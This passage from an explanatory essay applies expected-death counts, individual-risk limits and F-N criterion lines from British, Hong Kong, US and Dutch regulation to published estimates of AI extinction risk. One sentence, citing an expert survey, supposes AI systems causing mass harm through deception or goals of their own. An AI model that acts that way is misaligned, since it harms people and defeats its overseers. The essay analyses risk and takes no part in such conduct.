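If each of the five is equally likely to be right, each row has a one in five chance, and expected deaths are a fifth of the last column's total, or about 898 million. This is the same as multiplying the mean probability, 11.2%, by 8 billion. The median probability, 1%, gives 80 million. It would still give 80 million if D and E had both said 2%, because the median doesn't depend on how far above the middle the high answers are.

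A drawback of using the mean is that E alone accounts for 89% of the expected deaths. Without E, the figure drops from 898 million to 122 million. If E's estimate rose from 50% to 99%, the figure would rise by 784 million. A sceptic can't lower the figure by a comparable amount, because probabilities can't go below zero. If A's estimate fell to zero, the figure would fall by only 160,000.

The same thing happens with real estimates. The researchers' mean answer was 14.4%, which gives 1.15 billion expected deaths over the century, or about 12 million a year. That is nearly three times the result from the median. Averaging the yearly figures from the four worked cases gives 22 million a year, and Hubinger's figure accounts for 95% of that.

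*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports the mean forecast in March 2026 on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. It was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI responsible for about 3 percentage points. The AI share amounts to 240 million expected deaths, or 3.3 million a year, more than eight times the superforecasters' figure. Some of the gap may come from using a mean instead of a median, though the forecasters were also different people answering more than three years later.

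Whether E's forecast should dominate depends on why the forecasters disagree. If they hold different theories of how AI will develop, and one is right but nobody knows which, E's theory should get its share of the weight and the mean is appropriate. If they are all judging the same evidence with errors of different sizes, E's 50% might be mostly error, or E might have misread the question. A value near the middle of the forecasts would then be a better guess at the true probability.

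Even so, ignoring E requires a lot of confidence that E is wrong. Someone who gives E only a 5% chance of being right must still count 5% of 4 billion expected deaths, which is 200 million, more than twice the figure from the median. Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, so we can't use one to decide which forecasters deserve more weight.

The median is also unstable when opinion splits into two camps, as it does on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together a concerned group, which put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group, which put it at 0.12%. In a panel of 12 sceptics and 11 concerned people who each gave their group's figure, the median would be 0.12%. If we treat the catastrophe as extinction for simplicity, that is about 10 million expected deaths. If one sceptic changed sides, the median would jump to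 20%, or 1.6 billion expected deaths, while the mean would rise only from 9.6% to 10.5%.

With this much disagreement, it may be better not to give exact figures. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. It recommends placing the likelihood and severity of AI risks in broad bands, each perhaps ten times the one below, instead of looking for precise probabilities. Hubinger's estimate would then be tens of millions of expected deaths a year, the researchers' would be millions, and the superforecasters' would be hundreds of thousands. These bands still show how much the three estimates differ.

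### A death toll that no year would see

An obvious objection to all these figures is that, in the scenario Hubinger was describing, AI would never kill 84 million people a year for ten years. It would either kill everyone or, most likely, not. A 10% estimate means a 90% chance of no deaths from extinction and a 10% chance of 8 billion, so the expected figure of 800 million matches neither outcome.

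The usual reply is that an expectation is meant to rank gambles, not to predict a death toll. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, the astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994) called the asteroid figure of 3,000 deaths a year "very approximate" but useful "for comparisons with other risks". They compared it with the 3 million deaths a year that smoking then caused, and wrote that by this measure impacts were far from the most pressing problem.

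Ranking by expected deaths can favour a policy that will probably save nobody. Suppose one policy would cut the chance of extinction over the next decade from 10% to 9.9%, and another would prevent every road death for five years. The first has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of making any difference, but it ranks higher because it saves 8 million lives in expectation, compared with 5.8 million for the second.

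For most hazards, a government can justify choosing the option with fewer expected deaths because always doing so would lead to fewer deaths in the long run. Chapman similarly described the asteroid figures as "averaged over very long durations". This justification doesn't work for extinction, which can happen only once and would leave nobody to benefit from the average.

Comparing risks by expected deaths assumes that a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 8 billion people is worth as much as saving 8 million for certain. This is a value judgement, and someone who would rather prevent the road deaths has not made an arithmetic mistake. Others reject it because they think a ranking by expected deaths places the end of civilisation or of the species too low. Sagan and Ostro acknowledged the argument that such an event, however unlikely, is a different kind of disaster from deaths by smoking.

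## Calculating each person's annual risk

Expected deaths are a total for the whole world, but the British tolerability limits apply to one person's risk in one year. To find that risk, multiply the annual rate of the event by the person's chance of dying if it happens:

individual risk = annual rate × chance of dying if the event happens

In an accident at a chemical site, a person's chance of dying depends on their distance from it, the wind and whether they can take shelter. In an extinction event, that chance is 1 for everyone, so individual risk equals the annual rate of extinction. The most exposed person and the average person therefore face the same risk.

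If Hubinger is right that the chance of extinction is 10% in ten years, everyone alive has a 1.05% chance of dying from AI each year. That is about as high as the risk from all other causes, averaged over a lifetime, and about 105 times the British limit for the public, which is 1 in 10,000 a year. The annual risk is 5 times the limit using the median AI researcher's estimate, half the limit using the median superforecaster's, and one ten-thousandth of the limit using the sceptic's.

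The two middle results could easily change. For example, if half of the researchers' 5% probability is for disempowerment that kills nobody, each person's risk falls to about 2.6 times the limit.

On the superforecasters' estimates, an average person's annual risk from AI could exceed the limit if we also count catastrophes that leave survivors. The risk would be 1.6 in 10,000 if these catastrophes killed half of humanity on average, but 0.7 in 10,000, still under the limit, if they killed a tenth.

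### Stricter limits in Hong Kong and the United States

Hong Kong's limit is 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of the British one. *First Phase Development of the New Territories North* (2024), an impact assessment for a new district, applied this limit to the risks from a sewage works that produces biogas, a high-pressure gas pipeline and two filling stations. It mapped contours of equal individual risk, assuming that people are always present and never shelter or escape. The 1 in 100,000 contour lay entirely inside the boundary of the sewage works, so nobody outside faced a risk above the limit, and the district passed. For extinction, the pessimistic assumption about shelter and escape is correct, and a map would have no contours because the risk is the same everywhere.

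The United States bases its nuclear safety goal on the risks people already run. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, decided that people should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants, and it added two numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the Commission thought 0.1% was low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry.

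In the university lecture *Safety Goals Risk Informed Decision Making*, Kadak (2008) converts the objectives into yearly risks of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for cancer. The first number implies that the average American has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year.

A plant that misses these objectives is not automatically unsafe. The Commission said that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant, and that the goals do not replace its regulations. The objectives remain optional under its new rule for advanced reactors. Some commenters on the draft wanted the NRC to write them into the rule, and others wanted it to drop them. The NRC (2026) replied that developers may use them to show that a design is safe enough, or propose other measures of risk.

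Here are the four worked cases as multiples of each country's figure:

| Case | Individual risk per year | UK public limit (1 in 10,000) | Hong Kong limit (1 in 100,000) | US objective for prompt death (5 in 10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | 1 in 95 | 105 times | 1,050 times | 21,000 times |
| Median AI researcher | 1 in 1,950 | 5 times | 51 times | 1,000 times |
| Median superforecaster | 1 in 20,500 | half | 5 times | 98 times |
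| Sceptic | 1 in 100 million | one ten-thousandth | one thousandth | one fiftieth |

Only the superforecasters' result depends on the country, since their median meets the British standard but not those of Hong Kong and the United States. The sceptic's estimate meets every country's standard, while Hubinger's and the researchers' meet none. If the researchers' median is right, AI adds about as much to an American's risk of death as all accidents do now. The NRC aims to keep a nuclear plant's contribution to a thousandth of the accident risk.

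### From a limit back to a probability

The calculation can also convert an annual limit into an extinction probability. If a hazard's annual risk equals a limit L every year, the chance that it causes extinction within T years is 1 − (1 − L)^T. At the British public limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.9999^100, or just under 1%.

| A hazard exactly at | Yearly risk | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Expected deaths per year |
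|---|---|---|---|
| UK public limit | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 800,000 |
| Hong Kong limit | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 80,000 |
| UK broadly acceptable level | 1 in a million | 0.01% | 8,000 |
| US objective for prompt death | 5 in 10 million | 0.005% | 4,000 |

The British limit allows a smaller chance of extinction over shorter periods. Over ten years it allows 0.1%, so Hubinger's estimate would have to fall a hundredfold to meet it.

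The British test for individual risk gives strange results when applied to extinction. A technology with a 1% chance per century of killing everyone would just pass, even though its expected deaths per year would be about two-thirds of the number who die on the world's roads. Even at the broadly acceptable level, expected deaths would be 8,000 a year.

This is because regulators wrote these limits for small groups. If 100 neighbours live beside a plant at the British limit, one death is expected per century. In the Hong Kong district, the assessors estimated expected deaths from all the sites together at about 0.000025 a year in 2039, or one death every 40,000 years. An extinction hazard could meet the same Hong Kong limit with as many as 80,000 expected deaths a year, about three billion times the district's figure.

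This doesn't make the limits wrong, because they are meant to be fair to each person. The NRC's advisory committee said in 1985 that the cancer objective was a goal for individual risk "because it is not related to the number of persons affected". In 1980, the committee had proposed separate limits on the total number of deaths, with extra weight for large accidents, but the Commission's final statement kept only the two 0.1% objectives.

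Failing an individual limit is therefore more informative than passing one. If Hubinger or the median researcher is right, AI is too dangerous by the British limit on individual risk, regardless of how many people would die together. The median superforecaster's estimate falls within that limit, but the number of deaths could still make the risk unacceptable.

### The natural extinction rate

Another way to judge the limits is to ask how long humanity would have lasted if it had always faced a risk that high. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this reasoning in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* to put an upper limit on the yearly risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. They didn't need a list of those causes, because how long humans have survived reflects all of them, including any nobody has thought of.

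*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). For small risks, this is practically the same as the formula used for the annual rate. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be roughly one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat any higher rate as almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that. If the record covers the whole genus *Homo*, about 2 million years, the same one in ten standard gives a rate below 1 in 870,000.

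The British public limit, 1 in 10,000 per year, is higher than all three of these bounds. A species that faced that risk of extinction every year would last 10,000 years on average and would have about a 1 in 500 million chance of surviving for 200,000 years.

The most cautious upper bound on the natural rate is 1 in 14,000 per year. Hubinger's rate is about 150 times that bound, and the researchers' rate is 7 times it. The superforecasters' rate is slightly below that bound, but it is 4 times the bound of 1 in 87,000 and 42 times the bound of 1 in 870,000. Because these are upper bounds, the real natural rate could be far lower, which would make the multiples far higher.

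Survivorship bias could affect these bounds. Only a species that survived can look back at its record, so a long record might just be luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this by supposing that a species must reach some further stage, such as writing or science, before it can study its past. If it reaches that stage by chance at a steady rate, the bounds change by less than a factor of two, however slow the rate is. This is because, when extinction is very likely each year, the few species that develop science mostly do so quickly, and they would look back on a short history. The long human record would be uninformative only if science needed a fixed period of close to 200,000 years, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find implausible.

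None of this puts an upper limit on the risk from AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that they can give no similar guarantee for dangers that our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear war. But a new risk can also be compared with the natural rate. If a regulator copied the NRC's approach and allowed a technology to add no more than 0.1% to the natural risk of extinction, the allowance would be at most about 1 in 870 million a year, using the tightest bound, and even the sceptic's figure of 1 in 100 million would exceed it.

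### Extinction and car crashes

Individual risks are easy to compare with familiar dangers, but the comparisons are just as easy to get wrong. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* that, if one estimate was correct, a typical person was over five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. Robinson Meyer centred his Atlantic article, *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (2016), on this comparison, and other outlets repeated it.

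The calculation started from a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year, which comes to 9.5% over a century. For car crashes, Meyer used American figures of 1 in 9,395 a year, or 1 in 120 over a lifetime. Dividing the yearly extinction risk by the yearly crash risk gives a ratio of about 9, and dividing the century figure by the lifetime figure gives about 11.

Neither calculation gives five. BioEdge's *The end is nigh!*, another news item on the report, quoted the same "five times" but gave a different road risk, a chance "below 2%" of dying in a car crash over the next 100 years. 9.5% is about five times a figure just under 2%. The report probably used a worldwide rate, since roads kill a larger share of people worldwide than in the United States. Meyer's article, however, applied "five times" to the average American.

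The serious error was in the 0.1%, which came from the Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change. Stern's team assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction to decide how much weight to give to the welfare of future generations, who might never exist if humanity died out first. They didn't present it as a finding about how likely extinction is.

In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman (2016) traced how the assumption came to be presented as fact. He noted that the text of the 2016 report said the Stern Review had "suggested" the 0.1%, which was accurate but misleading. A full-page summary quotation in the same report then called it an "estimate", and Meyer presented it as one without the "if". Later, in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes*, Geier (2016) wrote in Fortune that the Stern Review believed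 the figure, and also converted 1 in 120 to 1.2% (it is 0.83%). *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, a summary by HughPickens.com on the technology site Slashdot, described the figure as an estimate of the extinction risk from climate change or accidental nuclear war.

A critic on Tumblr spotted the mistake. The Global Priorities Project, where most of the report's authors worked, published a correction that linked to the critic's post. The Atlantic changed its article, but the note explaining the change gave the yearly chance as .01, which Sandman pointed out was ten times too high.

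Natural dangers alone could not have supported the original claim. Even at the most cautious bound of 1 in 14,000 a year, an American would have been more likely to die in a car crash than in a natural extinction, and at 1 in 87,000, about nine times as likely. A yearly extinction risk of 0.1% would have to come almost entirely from dangers that people have created, and there is no long record from which to calculate those risks.

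Sandman thought the report's main point survived the correction. People take precautions against car crashes although a crash is unlikely on any given day, so they might sensibly do the same for extinction. Sandman's deeper criticism was that such statistics rarely persuade anyone. In Sandman's view, people judge a risk mostly by how much it upsets them, which Sandman calls "outrage". Outrage depends on things like whether the risk is familiar, chosen and under their control. People may also find extinction too awful to think about, or feel that they can do nothing to prevent it.

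An example Sandman first used in 1987 shows where individual risk can help. Hazard A kills 50 anonymous people a year across the United States. Hazard B has a one in ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people within a decade. Expected deaths are 50 a year for both, but Sandman judged that people would probably accept A and certainly not B, and he attributed the difference to outrage.

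Individual risk is a more sober reason for the same preference. Hazard A, spread over the American population of the time, gives each person about a 1 in 5 million chance of death a year, well inside the broadly acceptable region. Each resident near Hazard B has a 1.05% chance, 105 times the British limit. Hubinger's estimate implies the same risk for everyone on Earth.

### Checks for a comparison of this kind

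The mistakes of 2016 are easy to repeat with AI, and most of them take only a few minutes to catch.

- Find out who first used the probability, and for what. Hubinger, the surveyed researchers and the superforecasters were all stating how likely they thought an AI disaster was. Stern's team needed a number for an economic model.
- Use the same length of time on both sides. The lifetime risk of 1 in 120 covers about 78 years. Over 78 years, 0.1% a year comes to 7.5%, which is 9 times the car-crash risk. Meyer's and Geier's articles set a century beside a lifetime, which inflates the ratio to 11.
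- Compare the same people. The risk of extinction is equal for everyone, but the risk on the roads is not. On the superforecasters' median, the average person in the world is three times as likely to die on the road as from AI, while for an American at the 2016 rate it is only about twice as likely.
- Check how many people the event kills. The 2016 report was about disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity, which an average person might well survive.
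- Repeat the sum with other people's estimates. Across the four worked cases, death from AI ranges from 72 times as likely as death on the world's roads to about 14,000 times less likely. A headline that gives only one ratio mostly tells readers whose estimate the writer chose.

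## Plotting extinction on an F-N diagram

Limits on individual risk don't account for how many people would die together. An F-N diagram does, because its curve shows how often accidents kill N or more people. A criterion line on the same diagram shows the highest frequency the regulator will tolerate at each death toll. Extinction is easy to plot but much harder to compare with a criterion line, because many of the charts in use stop at 1,000 deaths.

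### From a list of accidents to a curve

Suppose a chemical site, invented like the earlier ones, has three possible accidents:

| Accident | Yearly chance | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| Gas leak | 1 in 500 | 10 |
| Explosion | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |

Every accident on the list kills at least one person, so F at N = 1 is the sum of all three chances, or 0.013 a year. The fire kills only one person, so from N = 2 to N = 10 F includes only the leak and the explosion, which total 0.003. From N = 11 to N = 100 only the explosion counts, and F is 0.001. Above N = 100, F is zero. An F-N curve can never rise from left to right, because any accident that kills at least 11 people also kills at least ten.

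The area under the curve equals expected deaths per year, because adding up F over every N counts each accident once for each person it kills. The explosion, for example, kills 100 people, so it counts towards F at every N from 1 to 100. For this site, the sum is 1 × 0.013 + 9 × 0.003 + 90 × 0.001, or 0.13 deaths per year. Multiplying each accident's deaths by its yearly chance and adding the results gives the same total.

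F-N diagrams have logarithmic axes, on which each equal step to the right multiplies the number of deaths by ten. This lets an accident that kills one person and an accident that kills thousands fit legibly on the same page, but readers cannot judge expected deaths by eye as they could on ordinary axes.

### Extinction as a flat line

A hazard that either kills everyone or does nothing has the simplest possible curve. Extinction counts as an accident with one or more deaths, with 1,000 or more, and with 8 billion, so F is the same at every N. On Hubinger's estimate, the curve is a horizontal line at 1.05 in 100 that stops at 8 billion deaths. On ordinary axes it encloses a rectangle with an area of 0.0105 × 8 billion, which is the 84 million expected deaths a year calculated earlier. On logarithmic axes, the stretch between 800 million and 8 billion deaths takes up only a tenth of the line,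 but it accounts for nine-tenths of the expected deaths. (The deaths of 99% and of 100% of humanity would look like the same point.)

For AI as a whole, the flat line is a minimum, because AI could also cause smaller disasters that would raise the left side of the curve. The superforecasters' median of 2.13% by 2100 for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity adds one step. It works out at 2.8 in 10,000 a year, so their curve is at or above that height up to 800 million deaths, then falls to 4.9 in 100,000 by 8 billion. The area under it is at least 570,000 expected deaths a year, compared with 390,000 for extinction alone.

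Leaving extinction off the diagram because it seems too unlikely would be similar to an omission that a Hong Kong court objected to. *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong* (Hung and Lee, 2020) describes the case. The airport authority wanted to build a fuel depot near a steel mill. Its risk assessment mentioned that a tank might lose all its fuel at once, but did not calculate the risk because it considered the event too improbable. The mill's owner challenged the permit and lost twice in the lower courts before the Court of Final Appeal quashed the permit in 2006.

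### A point near one million deaths

The superforecasters' forecasts don't specifically cover disasters with fewer than 800 million deaths. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) may provide a point further to the left. It reports a survey of 272 AI experts, held over three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030.

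They gave the highest probability, 21.5% on average, to "dangerous capabilities". This category covers AI systems that could do mass harm through means such as weapons design, deception and cyberattacks, whether by misuse, by accident or because a system has goals of its own. This estimate is for a scenario in which companies and governments add no new precautions. With practical and cost-effective precautions, it fell to 12%.

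A 21.5% probability over five years is equivalent to 4.7% a year, and 12% is equivalent to 2.5% a year. If every such catastrophe killed a million people, the point for the 4.7% rate would be at N = 1 million and F = 4.7 in 100 a year, more than four times the frequency on Hubinger's line.

But a catastrophe in this study didn't have to kill anyone. The study counted harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale intangible damage, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is far easier to reach, since a million deaths would be worth £1.65 trillion at the £1.65 million that HSE used as the value of preventing one death. The experts gave an 18% chance of catastrophe from AI concentrating power in a few hands, which might well happen without mass killing.

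The 4.7% is therefore an upper estimate of how often dangerous capabilities would kill a million people, and it could be far too high. Saeri and colleagues warn that the experts may have imagined different routes to the threshold, and that the levels for different kinds of harm may not match. Adding up all 24 probabilities wouldn't give a total for AI, because one disaster could belong to several categories.

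The result is consistent with the much lower estimates from forecasting tournaments. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these are for catastrophes that kill at least 800 million people. Any F-N curve should be lower at 800 million deaths than at one million.

### The British limit for 50 deaths

In 2001 Britain's HSE proposed that the risk of an accident at a major industrial site killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. We can compare this limit with the probability of extinction without extrapolating an F-N line, because "50 or more" has no upper bound. Britain's draft nuclear principles set a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 100 or more.

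| Case | Annual rate | Compared with the 50-death limit | Compared with the nuclear 100-death boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | 1.05 in 100 | 52 times | 1,050 times |
| Median AI researcher | 5.1 in 10,000 | 2.6 times | 51 times |
| Median superforecaster | 4.9 in 100,000 | a quarter | 5 times |
| Sceptic | 1 in 100 million | 1/20,000 | 1/1,000 |

Each multiple of the 50-death limit is half the corresponding multiple of the individual limit for the public, since 1 in 5,000 is twice 1 in 10,000. This is odd for a limit meant to control large accidents. At an ordinary site, an accident that kills 50 people leaves most of the town alive, so a 1 in 5,000 chance of such an accident can mean a much smaller risk for each resident. In an extinction everybody dies, so each person's risk equals the probability of the event, and any extinction hazard that meets the individual limit also meets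 the 50-death limit.

The superforecasters' estimate falls below the limit only if disasters with survivors are left out. F includes every accident that kills 50 people or more, so it should also cover the catastrophes that kill over a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters put the risk of those at 2.8 in 10,000 a year, which is 1.4 times the limit, whereas their estimate for extinction alone is a quarter of it. The Delphi experts' estimate of 4.7% a year is 236 times the limit, so the risk would still be too high even if only one in 200 of the catastrophes they had in mind killed 50 people or more.

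HSE based the limit on a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a group of industrial installations is close to people's homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. A government advisory committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous substances. HSE said the limit applied directly only to major industrial installations and might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

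In practice, a site can exceed the limit and stay open. When HSE wrote its guidance for chemical sites, its policy was not to force operators to reduce a risk that was purely societal. It asked them to take cheap measures voluntarily and to consider larger changes when old equipment needed replacing. *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009), an account of HSE's own work, reports that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major chemical sites were over the limit.

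### Extending the lines to 8 billion deaths

The 50-death limit treats an accident that kills 50 people and one that kills 8 billion the same. To ask for more safety as the death toll rises, a regulator needs a line, and a single point doesn't determine one. HSE's guidance assumed a slope of −1, which means that an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times rarer. Since 50 × 1/5,000 is 0.01, the line is:

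F = 0.01 / N

Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, show the chart that British companies use. It runs from 1 death to 1,000, and its lower line, a hundred times below the upper one, marks the broadly acceptable level. They also note that the guidance called the region above the upper line "uncomfortably high" instead of "intolerable", probably because of the policy of not enforcing it.

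Extending the upper line to 8 billion deaths gives a limit of 1.25 × 10⁻¹² a year, or once in 800 billion years. The chart covers three powers of ten, and the extension adds almost seven more.

TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the Dutch line for industrial sites as F = 0.001 / N², so ten times as many deaths require a frequency 100 times lower. At 8 billion deaths, the line is at 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year. Dutch authorities use it as a reference when they judge a site, and they must justify allowing the risk whether or not the site exceeds the line.

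Hong Kong's line has a slope of −1 up to 1,000 deaths, where it reaches one in a million a year. It then drops vertically to one in a billion (10⁻⁹). Hung and Lee, who worked for the city's environmental regulator, explain that the government added the drop to prevent disasters with more than 1,000 deaths in a very densely populated city, and that it treats anything rarer than one in a billion as effectively non-credible. The chart has no further line for larger disasters, so we can use 10⁻⁹ directly for extinction.

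| Case | UK point with slope −1 (limit 1.25 × 10⁻¹²) | Dutch line (limit 1.6 × 10⁻²³) | Hong Kong cut-off (limit 10⁻⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | 8.4 billion times | 6.7 × 10²⁰ times | 10 million times |
| Median AI researcher | 410 million times | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ times | 510,000 times |
| Median superforecaster | 39 million times | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ times | 49,000 times |
| Sceptic | 8,000 times | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ times | 10 times |

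All four cases now fail every test, including the sceptic's, which passed the 50-death test by a factor of 20,000. We can learn little about AI from the size of the failure, however, because the highest and lowest limits in the table differ by almost 14 orders of magnitude, while the four estimates differ by only six. Choosing the Dutch slope is enough to produce an alarming figure.

The lines are much closer together at the death tolls for which regulators drew them. At 100 deaths, the British line allows 1 in 10,000 a year, Hong Kong's 1 in 100,000 and the Dutch 1 in 10 million. The British limit is 1,000 times the Dutch one at 100 deaths, compared with 80 billion times at 8 billion deaths. Hong Kong's limit is stricter than the British one at 100 deaths but 800 times more lenient for extinction, because its chart ends at a frequency of 10⁻⁹ a year.

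The point where each flat line rises above the British one also shows how much the extension matters. Hubinger's line is above it from the first death, the researchers' from 20 deaths, the superforecasters' from 205 and the sceptic's only from one million. On a chart that stops at 1,000 deaths, the sceptic's risk would be in the broadly acceptable region throughout.

Some natural risks also exceed these limits. Asteroid impacts like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs happen once every 100 million years, which is 8,000 times as often as the extended British limit allows and ten times as often as the Hong Kong cut-off allows. It is hard to imagine how anyone could show that a technology meets the British limit of once in 800 billion years, since the chance of a mistake in the argument would be far greater than the risk itself.

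By 2020 every major hazardous installation in Hong Kong complied with the city's guidelines, including the cut-off, according to Hung and Lee. The rule works largely by keeping such sites away from crowded districts, so that no accident can reach 1,000 people. For instance, the government moved its explosives store from an island close to the city to caverns in a remote bay. Moving a site cannot protect people from a hazard that could reach everyone on Earth.

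### What each slope assumes

TU Delft gives the general form of a criterion line as C / N^α, where C sets the line's height and α sets its steepness. A slope of −1 means α = 1.

With α = 1, a single possible accident passes if F × N, its expected deaths per year, is no more than C. The British line therefore allows any one accident up to 0.01 expected deaths a year, or one per century, whether it would kill one person or everyone. Hubinger's 8.4 billion in the table is 84 million expected deaths a year divided by 0.01. For extinction alone, a slope of −1 adds only a limit by which to divide the expected deaths calculated earlier.

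A steeper line gives each death more weight when many people die together. In *F-N Criterion lines*, a set of slides, the engineer Niels Peter Høj calculates that if preventing one death in a single-death accident is worth 7 million Swiss francs, α = 2 makes each death in a 1,000-death accident worth 7 billion. The whole accident then counts as a loss of 7 trillion francs, compared with less than 100 trillion for the world's yearly output. Høj thinks it would be better to estimate the indirect damage from large accidents and count it separately.

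Applied to extinction, the same weighting values each person's death at 56 quadrillion francs, or more than 500 years of the world's output. There may be good reasons to treat extinction as worse than 8 billion separate deaths, but they can't be the reasons for the Dutch slope, because it applies the same formula to an accident that kills 20 people.

One argument for α = 2 is that large accidents are unpredictable. TU Delft describes a Dutch committee on flood defences that proposed limiting expected deaths plus three times the standard deviation, a measure of how far a year's deaths typically vary from the average. A 1 in 100 yearly chance of one death and a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 100 deaths both give 0.01 expected deaths a year, but the standard deviation is about 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second. For a rare accident, the standard deviation is roughly N × √F, so if N rises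 tenfold, F has to fall a hundredfold to keep it constant, which is a slope of −2.

The more common argument is that the public minds one accident with 1,000 deaths more than 1,000 accidents with one death each. The evidence for this is weak. O'Donnell reports that a literature review for HSE found little sign that people object to large death tolls as such. They respond more strongly to dreaded kinds of accident, to accidents that seem to warn of future danger, and to accidents for which a company or the government is to blame. DNV GL, a risk consultancy that reviewed safety criteria for the European Maritime Safety Agency in 2015, cites surveys that tested the argument directly. After separating out blame and lack of control, the surveys found that the public didn't support giving extra weight to accidents with many deaths.

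Those findings are about ordinary disasters, and people might answer differently about extinction. But AI has nearly all the features that the review found do matter, so public alarm about AI wouldn't by itself show that the number of deaths deserves extra weight.

Even one country can use different slopes for different hazards. The thesis *How safe is safe enough?* notes that Dutch rules for industrial hazards give large death tolls extra weight, while the cost-benefit analyses for Dutch flood defences count every death equally. A flood can kill far more people than most chemical accidents, so a stronger Dutch dislike of large disasters can't by itself explain the difference.

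### How criterion lines can contradict themselves

Criterion lines of any slope have a more basic problem. *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that using them can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent judgements. Its consistency condition is that if two systems are each exactly at the limit, the two together should be exactly at the limit set for the pair. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) restates the proof with a small counterexample.

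The line F = 1 / N, for example, is far too lenient for real use but keeps the numbers simple. One system has an accident every ten years that kills 10 people. Another has an accident every hundred years that kills 100. Each just touches the line, because 0.1 × 10 and 0.01 × 100 both equal 1.

Suppose we treat the two systems as one and double the allowance to 2 / N. Accidents that kill ten or more people happen 0.11 times a year, and the line allows 0.2, so the combined system is at 55% of its limit. For accidents that kill 100 or more, it is at 50%. Each system was at its limit on its own, but together they leave almost half the allowance unused, even though neither has changed. Expected deaths don't have this problem because they simply add, from one a year for each system to two a year for the pair.

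This inconsistency could let an operator with two failing systems pass by asking the regulator to assess them together. If accidents in both systems were 1.8 times as frequent, each system would be 80% over its own limit, but the pair would be at 99% of the joint limit. Keeping the original 1 / N limit for the pair doesn't help, because two systems that each pass would then fail together, at 110% of the limit.

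The problem arises because the accidents have different death tolls, so it doesn't affect the flat line for extinction, which has only one. If two companies each created a separate risk of extinction, their rates would add up, and doubling the allowance would give a consistent answer. Contradictions become possible once the curve also includes smaller AI disasters, as any realistic curve would.

Evans and Verlander also objected that whether a hazard meets a criterion line depends only on the worst point on its curve. Høj illustrates this with two curves that are both just acceptable under a line of 0.01 / N. One touches the line at a single point and has 0.01 expected deaths a year. The other follows the line from 1 death to 1,000 and has 0.075, or 7.5 times as many. On a diagram that extends to 8 billion deaths, the ratio could reach 23, so two technologies that are both just acceptable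 could differ 23-fold in expected deaths.

Evans and Verlander preferred to minimise average harm instead of checking the F-N curve one point at a time. A regulator using this approach can still treat some deaths or accidents as worse than others, by assigning a harm to each outcome before averaging over all of them.

These objections apply to criterion lines, but the curve itself is still useful. O'Donnell described it as the generally accepted way to present societal risk, because it shows whether most of the danger comes from frequent small accidents or rare large ones, which a single figure for expected deaths can't show. For example, plotting the superforecasters' estimates showed that their result on the 50-death test depended on disasters with survivors.

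### The move to expected deaths

HSE came to a similar view about weighting, so it preferred unweighted expected deaths in its guidance for chemical sites. A second report for HSE, on public reactions to major disasters, found some support for considering scale in the decision as a whole, but according to O'Donnell, the balance of opinion was against including it in the numbers.

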